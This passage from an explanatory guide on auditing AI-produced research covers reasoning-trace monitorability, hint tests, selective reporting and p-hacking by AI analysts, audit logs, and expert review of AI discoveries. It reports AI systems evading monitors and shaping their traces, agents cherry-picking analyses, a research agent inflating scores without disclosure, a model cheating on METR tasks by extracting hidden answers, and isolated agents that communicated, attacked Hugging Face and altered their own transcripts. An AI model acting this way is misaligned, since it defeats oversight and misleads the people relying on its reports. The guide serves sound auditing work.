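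Traces can become less informative even when they are hidden. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, including more that are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, much of the gap disappeared.

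In a few tests, the trace still omitted something that influenced the answer. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that appeared independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers did mention the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so reading the answer as well as the trace can help reveal a hint's influence in this kind of test.

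The most direct evidence on the argument from necessity is how much Astra can do without writing anything. AISI measured the difficulty of maths problems by how long they take a person, and estimated the difficulty at which a model solves half of them with no written steps. This was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and gives a separate estimate of about 15 to 40 minutes. The team behind that estimate had earlier expected models to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra may not need to write out its reasoning on tasks where older models did, so results from 2025 need to be repeated on Astra before anyone assumes they apply to it.

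Astra also has more control over the form of its traces. OpenAI measures this with harmless instructions, such as using only lowercase letters in the trace. In March, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of 10,000-character traces, and researchers found that reinforcement learning reduced this control. Astra's control increased during that training. It followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

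According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra can evade OpenAI's monitors in some tests when told to, and GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in certain cases.

The cause of the decline is not clear. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of Astra's network uses "recurrent depth", which passes data through the same layers repeatedly. This design allows more computation before each written word, and it worried safety experts. OpenAI stated in the system card that it was quite confident the new architecture had not caused Astra's greater control over its traces. It was also fairly confident that no grader had put significant direct pressure on the traces.

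A later OpenAI study, described by Inc. Russia, does list architecture among the reasons why traces have become less transparent since GPT-5, along with training methods and the wish to save computing power. Both statements may be true, because control over a trace is different from the amount of reasoning in it. Earlier OpenAI research, mentioned in the same article, found that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger one with a short trace and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power.

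An auditor should record the exact model and its reasoning setting, because evidence that one version's traces are informative may not apply to the next. For example, at OpenAI's medium setting, Astra's traces are substantially shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What executable code changes

Code can make part of the link between the written reasoning and the answer certain. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023) describes a system that does this in two stages. First, a language model translates the question into a program, with comments that explain each part. Then an ordinary interpreter or solver runs the program, and its output is the answer, which the model cannot change.

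An auditor has to test whether a step in prose reasoning affects the answer, but in this design the effect follows from how the program runs. For example, changing the leaflet program's lower price from 8 cents to 9 raises the output by 1,600 cents, because the program multiplies that price by 1,600 leaflets. The interpreter skips comments, so they don't affect the output and can describe a calculation that the code doesn't perform.

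In most of today's assistants, by contrast, the model writes code, reads the output and then composes an answer, so it can still misquote the result, ignore it, or run several programs and selectively report one result. To link the answer to the code, the auditor needs a run log that shows which program the answer came from, and must then rerun that program. The program must also do the calculation rather than just print 29300.

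Even with a genuine calculation, the reason for choosing that program remains unknown. Take the ambiguous price list from the start, which gives a bill of 293 or 253 euros depending on how one reads it. Suppose the customer mentions that a colleague makes it 253, and the model writes this:

```
order = 2600
# Large orders get the lower price on every leaflet
price = 8 if order > 1000 else 12
print(4500 + order * price)
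```

The program certainly produced the figure it prints, 25300, and the comment correctly states how the price list was read. But neither shows whether the model chose that reading because of the wording or because of the colleague. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their design, which doesn't guarantee anything about how the model arrives at its translation.

The auditor can at least run a hint test on the programs. Suppose the auditor sends the request ten times with the colleague's remark and ten times without it, then runs all 20 programs on the same order. If nine of the programs written with the remark give 253, and three of those written without it do, *R* is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or two thirds. The remark would then have caused the interpretation used in roughly six of the nine. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether a trace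 acknowledges the remark, and the test works even when the provider hides the trace.

The auditor can also compare the same 20 programs line by line to see which lines the influence changed. The programs will probably differ only in the line that sets the price, which narrows the question for the shop's owner to whether the lower price applies to the first 1,000 leaflets.

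## Finding out what was left out

Suppose the print shop asks a model whether the bulk discount made any difference, and the model reports that schools placed larger orders afterwards, with a p-value of 0.03. The script runs and matches its description, and every step of the trace is sound. But the model had also compared 19 other groups of customers, such as restaurants and estate agents, found nothing, and left them out of the report. Rerunning the script or reading the trace for the schools would not reveal those other comparisons.

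### One result out of twenty

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the discount had no effect. The assumption of no effect is called the null hypothesis. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so a test of a true null hypothesis gives a false positive 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is

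1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So even if the discount had no effect, the model had a 64% chance of finding a "significant" group to report. The figure of 0.03 would be right if the model had picked schools before looking at the data, but it picked them afterwards.

An auditor who knows the number of tests can correct for it. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.6, which is too high to count as evidence. Better still, the shop can test the schools alone on next year's orders, which weren't used to single them out.

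If a result can pass its check by luck, the auditor needs to know how many attempts there were. A statistical test can give a false positive by luck, and faulty code can pass a few weak tests the same way. But a Lean proof found on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first, because a false theorem can't pass the kernel by luck.

### How AI analysts search and select

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, the lowest rate of the four. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate was 98%. Asking for a compelling finding more or less invites a search, so the rates should be lower when the client specifies the exact test. Some agents corrected for multiple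 tests without being asked, but this didn't fix the problem, because they had chosen which tests to run and count after seeing the data.

The researchers also found a way to measure the search without a log. They reset the agent and run it again with the same prompt on many random subsamples of the data. They run the originally reported analysis on each subsample too, and call a subsample favourable if the p-value is as low as the reported one. Then they calculate

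λ = (share of favourable subsamples on which the agent picks that analysis) / (share of all subsamples on which it does)

By Bayes' rule, a low p-value is λ times as common among the analyses the agent picks as it should be, so the correction multiplies the p-value by λ. If the results don't influence the agent's choice, λ is about 1. On data about immigration and support for the welfare state, λ was 2.42 for GPT-6-Luna, which would raise a p-value of 0.03 to 0.07. That model had explicitly tried to restrain its own search. Claude Sonnet 5.5, working on a different dataset, settled on the same analysis every time. The method requires many reruns of the same model and works only if nobody changed the prompt after seeing results.

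Reviewers who see only the final report are unlikely to notice that its model was selected from many. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a short statement of belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged in later rounds. In one case, two agents found a similar negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent accepted it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and tried other models. The choice of which model to report further widened the gap between agents with opposite beliefs.

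An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%). In a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts judged 31 (78%) to be free of major errors. The reviewers received a method summary about as detailed as one in a typical publication, and most of their verdicts were probably fair. Each analysis was defensible by itself, and a reader would have needed the other 99 analyses to see how the agent had arrived at it.

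Selection can also happen in the wording of the conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a prompt that favoured the hypothesis hardly changed the agents' estimates. But with that prompt, one agent's conclusions supported the hypothesis almost every time, and only 2 in 20 quoted a decision rule set in advance, down from 10 in 20. An auditor should therefore compare the conclusion with the plan, even if the numbers look normal.

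This happens in companies too. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing days with unfavourable results.

AI agents don't always leave out unfavourable results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two AI-run projects by reading the raw model calls and all the code. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of the 11 people surveyed expected them to cherry-pick. Two projects are a small sample, but they show that checking the logs can also clear an agent of suspicion.

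### What to ask for

| Record | How to use it |
|---|---|
| Full run log | Find the run behind the reported result, then list every other run that addressed the same question |
| Version history of the plan, code and report | Look for tests that disappeared and for rules that changed after a result came in |
| Discarded analyses | Separate crashes from analyses that finished and gave a different answer |
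| Number of attempts | Correct the p-values, or calculate a success rate |
| Compute used | Divide the total by the cost of one run and compare the answer with the number of runs in the log |
| Human intervention | Check whether anyone changed the prompt, stopped a run or chose between results after seeing them |

Before the work starts, the auditor should ask for a record to be kept. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that an analyst once had to make an effort to leave no trail, whereas work with an AI assistant leaves no auditable record unless someone sets one up.

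Compute is a useful cross-check because an auditor can get the figure from the provider's bill instead of from the developer. If one training run takes 12 minutes and the bill covers 50 hours, there was time for about 250 runs, and a log with 30 entries needs explaining. The check is useless for analyses that need little compute. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, an agent fitted all 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

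*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to re-examine published papers. In one paper, the published choice of sample was the only one of several variants that gave a p-value below 0.05. Another paper left out a test that had appeared in an earlier public version, and the test showed no effect when the agents reproduced it. The study treats these patterns as informative but not as evidence of intent to mislead, since analyses can change during review and space is limited. The auditor should record the omission and ask for the reason.

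If the discarded analyses no longer exist, the auditor can generate substitutes. Miao and colleagues have agents run many plausible analyses of the same data, then calculate an "m-value", the share of those analyses with results at least as extreme as the reported one. They applied this to a study in which many human research teams had analysed the immigration data, and 13.5% of the teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' results. A low m-value doesn't make an analysis wrong, because the best method may be an unusual one. The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents select as plausible.

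### How much the logs help

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much logs and code help an auditor. The study checked Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and using test scores to choose what to report.

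The researchers invented a task so that it couldn't have been in the systems' training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

In a test of benchmark selection, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory each had to choose four of 20 datasets, which had random names and spanned five levels of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest level when the prompt gave the best known score on each dataset, and 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and usually chose the first four datasets on the list.

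To test for leakage, they gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label, so a method without leakage should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the test data. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% after using only part of the data or making up its own. The finished papers did not always disclose this.

The third test gave the systems a choice of two equally suitable metrics and made the results look worse on one of them. Neither system seemed to choose the more favorable metric on purpose, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which metric the prompt listed first.

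The clearest fault was selection by test score. A test set is meant to measure how well a method works on new data, so using it to choose between methods inflates the result. Both systems have a step that rates their own experiments and picks the best. The researchers gave this step five experiments, ranked by their training and validation results, and then reversed the test scores so that the worst experiment had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst experiment before the change, but picked it in 49% of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

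They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for each fault in 200 projects, half of them faulty. It read either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Recall, paper alone | False positives, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False positives, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
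| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Recall for selection by test score doubled with almost no extra false alarms, because the model could compare the reported experiment with the others.

A false-positive rate of 30% is still high. If one project in ten were faulty, only about 22% of the flags would be correct, so someone has to check each flagged point in the log. The result may also be too favourable, because the researchers planted some faults by hand and altered the logs to match. They did this for faults that were rare or absent in the systems' own work. In a real audit, the log may not contain the evidence. Today's stronger models would probably do better with the same files.

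### What time stamps and signatures prove

A time stamp from an outside service proves that a file with a particular hash existed by a certain date. A digital signature proves that someone with the right key signed that exact file. Neither proves that the contents are true or complete. A developer could have five analysis plans time-stamped and show the auditor only the one that worked. Dates from the developer's own computer, including those in a Git history, are weaker evidence because the developer can change the clock.

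Each log entry can also contain the hash of the one before it, forming a chain. If an outsider holds the latest hash, nobody can delete or alter an earlier entry unnoticed. The chain doesn't cover runs that were never logged, such as those on another machine.

Time stamps are most useful for showing that the plan came before the results. Depositing the plan with a public registry beforehand is called preregistration. In *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for brain-scan studies, an agent turns the research question into a plan, and the system hashes the plan before anything reads the outcome data. Fixed scripts then run the analysis. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) restricts what its agents can see. The agents that prepare the data may not test the effect being studied, and one agent fixes the full list of alternative analyses before any agent runs them.

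A time stamp can't show what researchers already knew when they wrote a plan. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people value in AI responses, had a time-stamped plan, written before the researchers estimated their main models. We know only from their disclosure that they had already calculated several correlations by then, including one between a response's length and its rating.

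Preregistration is even weaker when a language model does the analysis, for example by labelling thousands of texts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that a researcher can run such an analysis, revise it and run it again at any time, including before registering it. The paper proposes preregistering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can have tried it out on that model first.

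An audit also needs a rule for abandoned runs. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a protocol in which every confirmatory test that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for false positives, even if it never finishes. Stopping a run that looks bad and starting another therefore uses up more of the allowance.

Once the work is done, the auditor can mark each analysis in the report as planned or added later. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of AI alerts, includes such a list. The list also records that one result was the opposite of the registered prediction and that the rules for excluding data differed from the registered ones. The researchers reran the main tests under the registered rules, and the conclusions held.

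### When reading the transcripts changes the score

METR's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It is based on over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often passed by exploiting faults in the test environment or breaking the rules of the task. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A score sheet would record this as a pass like any other, but the transcript of the model's actions and reasoning shows how it passed.

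| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same runs therefore give a time horizon of a day and a half of work or nearly seven working weeks, depending on how cheating is counted. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest assumes that METR caught all the cheating, since any it missed still counts as success. It also treats the model as unable to do the tasks it cheated on, though it might have done some of them honestly. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

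Anyone who reports a score like this should state how many passes a reader inspected, what counted as cheating, and how the score changes under the other rules.

### Counting agents and explaining them

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces.

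The records showed that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. These numbers are approximate, partly because the data was missing a small fraction of the communication. But they are counts, so someone else with the same files could repeat them.

The motive had to be inferred from what the agents wrote to each other and in their traces, which may leave out part of what drove them. According to the report, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. A trace can also be good evidence that an agent believed something without being evidence that the belief was true. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had got their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI hadn't built such a check.

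Even the transcripts weren't fully reliable. Agents had made small changes to roughly 7% of those the investigators evaluated. An audit log should therefore be written by a system that the agent can't access. The three investigators also had far too much text to analyze themselves, so they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". The investigators made mistakes too. They first thought a term in the messages meant a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

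Investigators would need more than transcripts to get better evidence of what caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to be able to interview staff, search the training data for similar incidents, and run the models involved to try to reproduce the behaviour. If changing one circumstance made the behaviour appear or disappear, that would be stronger evidence of its cause than any explanation the agents wrote.

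### The problems the model didn't solve

OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts cover only problems the company believes its model solved. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve, and considers doing so a normal part of open science. Infobae reports that, by OpenAI's own account, there are thousands of these.

If OpenAI also published the model's failed attempts, mathematicians could see how often it succeeds and on what kinds of problem, which nobody can work out from a list of solved ones. They could also see how often it had written a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong, which would help them decide how far to trust the manuscripts that have no Lean proof. The failures wouldn't weaken any proof that Lean has accepted.

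They would also need to know who chose the problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, and OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. A model that can choose its own problems may choose ones it is likely to solve, so mathematicians couldn't learn much from its success rate about how it would do on their own problems.

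## What still needs someone who knows the subject

Suppose the print shop's report has passed every check so far. The script leaves out cancelled orders, a rerun gives the same figures, and the log contains no discarded analyses. The average order did rise after the discount. But the owner wants to know whether to keep the discount, which depends on profit.

Say the shop used to charge 12 cents for every leaflet. A customer who ordered 2,000 paid 285 euros, including the set-up fee. With the discount, the same customer orders 2,600 and pays 293 euros. The shop takes in 8 euros more but has to print 600 more leaflets, which cost it 12 euros even at 2 cents each. Comparing the report with its specification wouldn't reveal the loss, because the shop had asked about the average order. Someone who knows the business has to notice that this was the wrong question.

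### Accuracy by kind of claim

Expert ratings of individual statements in AI-written research give some idea of where expert judgement matters most. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from Edison Scientific. Given a dataset and a research goal, the system works for up to 12 hours and writes reports in which every statement links to code or a publication. The team took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to test each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos relied on.

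| Kind of statement | Share rated accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| From the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The counts follow from the percentages and the total of 102. With only 19 interpretive statements, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The company ran the evaluation itself. When a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

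The drop is still large, and provenance checks wouldn't predict it, because the interpretive statements have links too. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and they report that it makes overly strong claims.

One Kosmos report, on a gene variant linked to type 2 diabetes, shows how this can happen. Kosmos searched several databases for evidence that any of 12 regulatory proteins control the genes near the variant. It found one significant match, for a protein called ATF3, with a p-value of 0.042. Another match for ATF3 had a p-value of 0.31. Kosmos then proposed a protective pathway in the pancreas that involves ATF3.

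A program could correct the 0.042 for the number of searches. But the database entry behind it is labelled "GM12878", which a biologist would recognise as a line of white blood cells, so it is weak evidence about the pancreas. Mitchener and colleagues found support for the proposal in separate pancreas data, but it concerns one of the nearby genes rather than ATF3.

### Whether the data can answer the question

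An analysis can be calculated correctly and still use data that can't settle the question. In another test, Kosmos analysed measurements from the brains of 17 mice to find out why cooling protects the brain from injury. Other researchers had already analysed the same data, and Kosmos's figures matched theirs almost perfectly for the 15 substances compared.

Both analyses pointed to nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Cells can make nucleotides from scratch or recycle them from used parts. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling more. To rule out new production, it compared the amounts of finished nucleotides with the amounts of their raw materials and found no strong relationship.

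But the data give the amount of each substance at a single moment. That can't show how fast cells make or use it, just as the depth of water in a bath doesn't show how far the tap is open. Finding the rate would take measurements over time, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge. The code, numbers and column labels could all pass their checks, and a reader who had never worked with such data would probably accept the conclusion.

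### Whether the assumptions fit

An assumption can be just as hard to see when it is part of the method. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, researchers gave Kosmos protein measurements from small pools of neurons from ten patients. They had ordered the pools along a scale that closely follows how much tau protein has built up in the cells. Kosmos found that proteins that form the material around cells began to decline at 0.58 on this scale. Neurons start to count as tau-positive at about 0.5, which suggests that the decline comes after the tau buildup.

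Resampling the data gave the same turning point, and so did a second method of calculating it. But both depend on assuming that a neuron with a little tau is at an earlier stage than a neuron with a lot. The measurement destroys the cell, so nobody can follow one neuron over time to check. If some neurons never accumulate much tau, or do so by a different route, ranking neurons by tau does not put them in order of stage.

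The researchers call the scale "pseudotime", so readers have some warning that it isn't actual time. An auditor can find the assumption by asking what the chart's horizontal axis measures, but judging whether the assumption is safe requires someone who studies the disease.

### A sound answer to a smaller question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on whole research projects. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on graphics processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. One got a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

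The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and supplied code to reproduce their results. An auditor who only reran the code would have found little to object to.

One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from what it has seen before. The agent tried six statistics based on the model's internal activity. None gave an advantage, and the agent concluded in its paper that the internals offer no usable signal. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". At best, the experiments showed whether those six statistics help on the datasets the agent had chosen.

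The other agent studied how to control a model's personality traits. It had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Its reviewer, David Africa, found the experiments "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had made choices after seeing results.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they have not yet reported results for the stronger models released since.

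### What a discovery means

A correct search can still leave many questions open, as a dispute about an enzyme shows. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had made the discovery "autonomously". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria.

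Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a common gene-editing tool, as a pattern of repeats. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the discovery might be a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell.

Nobody knows yet what the system does. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* explains that the resemblance to CRISPR is structural. Anthropic's first experiments found that the repeats produce several separate short RNAs, which suggests that they have some function. The experiments don't establish that the enzyme uses these RNAs or that it can edit DNA. A reader without a background in biology could easily take "CRISPR-like" to mean that the system can edit DNA.

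### Whether it is new

Anthropic said it knew of no earlier published work on the system. But according to Diario TI, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described an enzyme of this kind and a stretch of non-coding DNA beside its gene. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with a second gene nearby and propose that the three parts belong together.

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had found the repeats and the associated protein more than a year earlier but hadn't published the finding. In 2023, a company Mestre once advised had filed a patent that covers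 the enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

The answer depends on where the auditor looks. A literature search could turn up the 2021 paper, and a patent search could turn up the 2023 filing, but the auditor would have had to ask a specialist to learn about the repeats. "Not previously published" may well be accurate, but "previously unknown" is wrong if Mestre is right.

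Specialists can also identify which part of a result is new. In November, Anthropic reported that bacteria and viruses can make vaults, hollow protein particles previously known from animals and plants. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) quotes the biochemist Edward Marcotte, who wasn't surprised that Claude had found matching proteins in a database, because earlier research had pointed to them. He thought the real advance was the laboratory evidence that the particles form.

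### Who deserves credit

Mestre had used Claude in his research for years and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. Mestre later told CNN that he couldn't show that the company had taken his work. According to Scripps News, he now thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

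Publishing the exact prompts would settle part of this by showing how much direction the agents had. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from, but The Irish Times notes that they didn't describe their exact prompts. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats while reading the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of how the search went, but they can't show whether something in the training data made Claude more likely to notice the pattern, and only Anthropic can search that data.

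Even with complete records, an auditor can only list who did what, and people in the field have to decide what each part was worth. Someone chose the enzyme family, picked the examples and tested the find in a laboratory. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and advises Anthropic's project on them, finds it hard to tell how much of that result is due to Claude and how much to the company's money, Qubit reports.

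### Eighteen reviews of ten proofs

In mathematics, a proof assistant does much of the checking, but reviewers still have plenty to do. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal model, with Lean proofs of the main theorems. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of individual chapters and finds no surviving confirmed error of substance in any principal result.

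This is weaker than it may sound, because the 18 documents don't come from 18 independent reviewers, and nobody has reconstructed all ten proofs. Three chapters have only one assessment. Some reviewers recalculated constants, while others looked mainly at the argument's structure.

Chapter 8, on the volume of certain geometric bodies, has been only partly checked. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. The other asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to verify independently, but didn't claim that any step was false. Sienicki and Sienicki record the checking as incomplete and argue against averaging the two recommendations.

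In Chapter 6, the mistake was the reviewers'. A formula in the proof contains the probability of failure, written as a symbol for success with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula seemed to be about success. The reviewers reported an error in the proof, which was reasonable given the altered formula, and withdrew their objection after looking at the typeset page.

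The reviewers of Chapter 5 approve of the proofs but ask for a more careful account of what is new, which a Lean proof cannot show. The general methods were already established, and the new part is the constructions that make them work for this problem.

Later work can give better evidence for a theorem than another reading of its proof. Chapter 7 concerns the closest vector problem, the problem of finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given position in *n* dimensions. By OpenAI's theorem, even getting within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the smallest distance is hard. A later preprint by Z. Song raises this factor to almost *n*^(1/8). For a million dimensions, the factors are about 1.035 and 5.6. If the definitions and assumptions match, Song's stronger theorem implies OpenAI's, so OpenAI's conclusion would hold even if its proof had a gap.

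The Sienickis organised the review project they assess and wrote some of the reviews, including the one with the missing bar. They also used generative AI to help write the article. They disclose all this. They have also published the reports, which a mathematician who doubts the summary can read.

### How reliable experts are

Experts often disagree. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures are consistent because two committees that each accept 25 of 100 papers, with about half of those in common, disagree on about 25 of the 100.

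Whether a paper is good enough for a conference is more a matter of taste than whether a step is valid. The two verdicts on Chapter 8 differed on how much detail a proof needs, rather than on whether it was wrong. Disagreement is therefore likely to be greatest on significance and novelty, which programs also can't settle.

Experts can also misjudge AI systems' abilities. Before the two projects with Claude Opus 4.8, nine of 11 people surveyed expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them. An expert who says "a model could never have done this" may be relying on experience with an older model.

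Experts are likely to tire because AI systems produce so much text to check. A Kosmos report contains three or four findings, each with about 25 claims. At 15 minutes each, 100 claims take 25 hours to check. An auditor can spread the work over several days and give each expert the claims in a different order, so the same ones don't always come last.

Experts may also defer to a fluent explanation. Gustavo Sudre, a professor of genomic neuroimaging and AI at King's College London, worries that scientists will get lazy and stop using their own judgement about whether a result is meaningful. Edison's procedure offers some protection because the scientists had to do their own analysis or search before giving a verdict.

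The auditor can test how well an expert is doing by mixing in a few claims with known faults and a few known to be sound, after telling the expert that some items are tests. If the expert catches six of ten planted faults, the recall is 60%. Ten items give only a rough estimate, and planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, but auditors rarely have even this much information about a human reviewer.

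### Judgements that models are taking over

Models now do some of this work. The AI reader spotted an implausible atomic radius in Dong's data study. A few years ago, that radius would have been a good example of why a chemist should look at the data.

The reader needed only general chemistry, a description of each column and a single row whose values contradicted each other. The test didn't cover whether average atomic radius is a good predictor of superconductivity, which is the kind of judgement a physicist would make.

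The strongest evidence for AI judgement comes from the two rejected papers. The agents had AI reviewers read their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Nguyen called one paper's conclusion from a few failed signals "a huge leap", and an AI reviewer had written that six hand-designed statistics don't establish that no advantage exists. Africa thought the traits in the other paper looked hand-picked, and an AI reviewer had described them as "the friendliest possible case".

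But the AI reviews listed these objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. We can't tell from this how good its judgement is, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right each time. We don't know how often it would reject a good paper. For now, it makes sense to have a model list possible objections and an expert decide which of them matter.

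AI agents may also be starting to take over from experts in deciding what deserves a closer look. Sudre sees the enzyme search as a real change because the agents had to judge what was interesting in the data. He adds that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

### Putting the question to an expert

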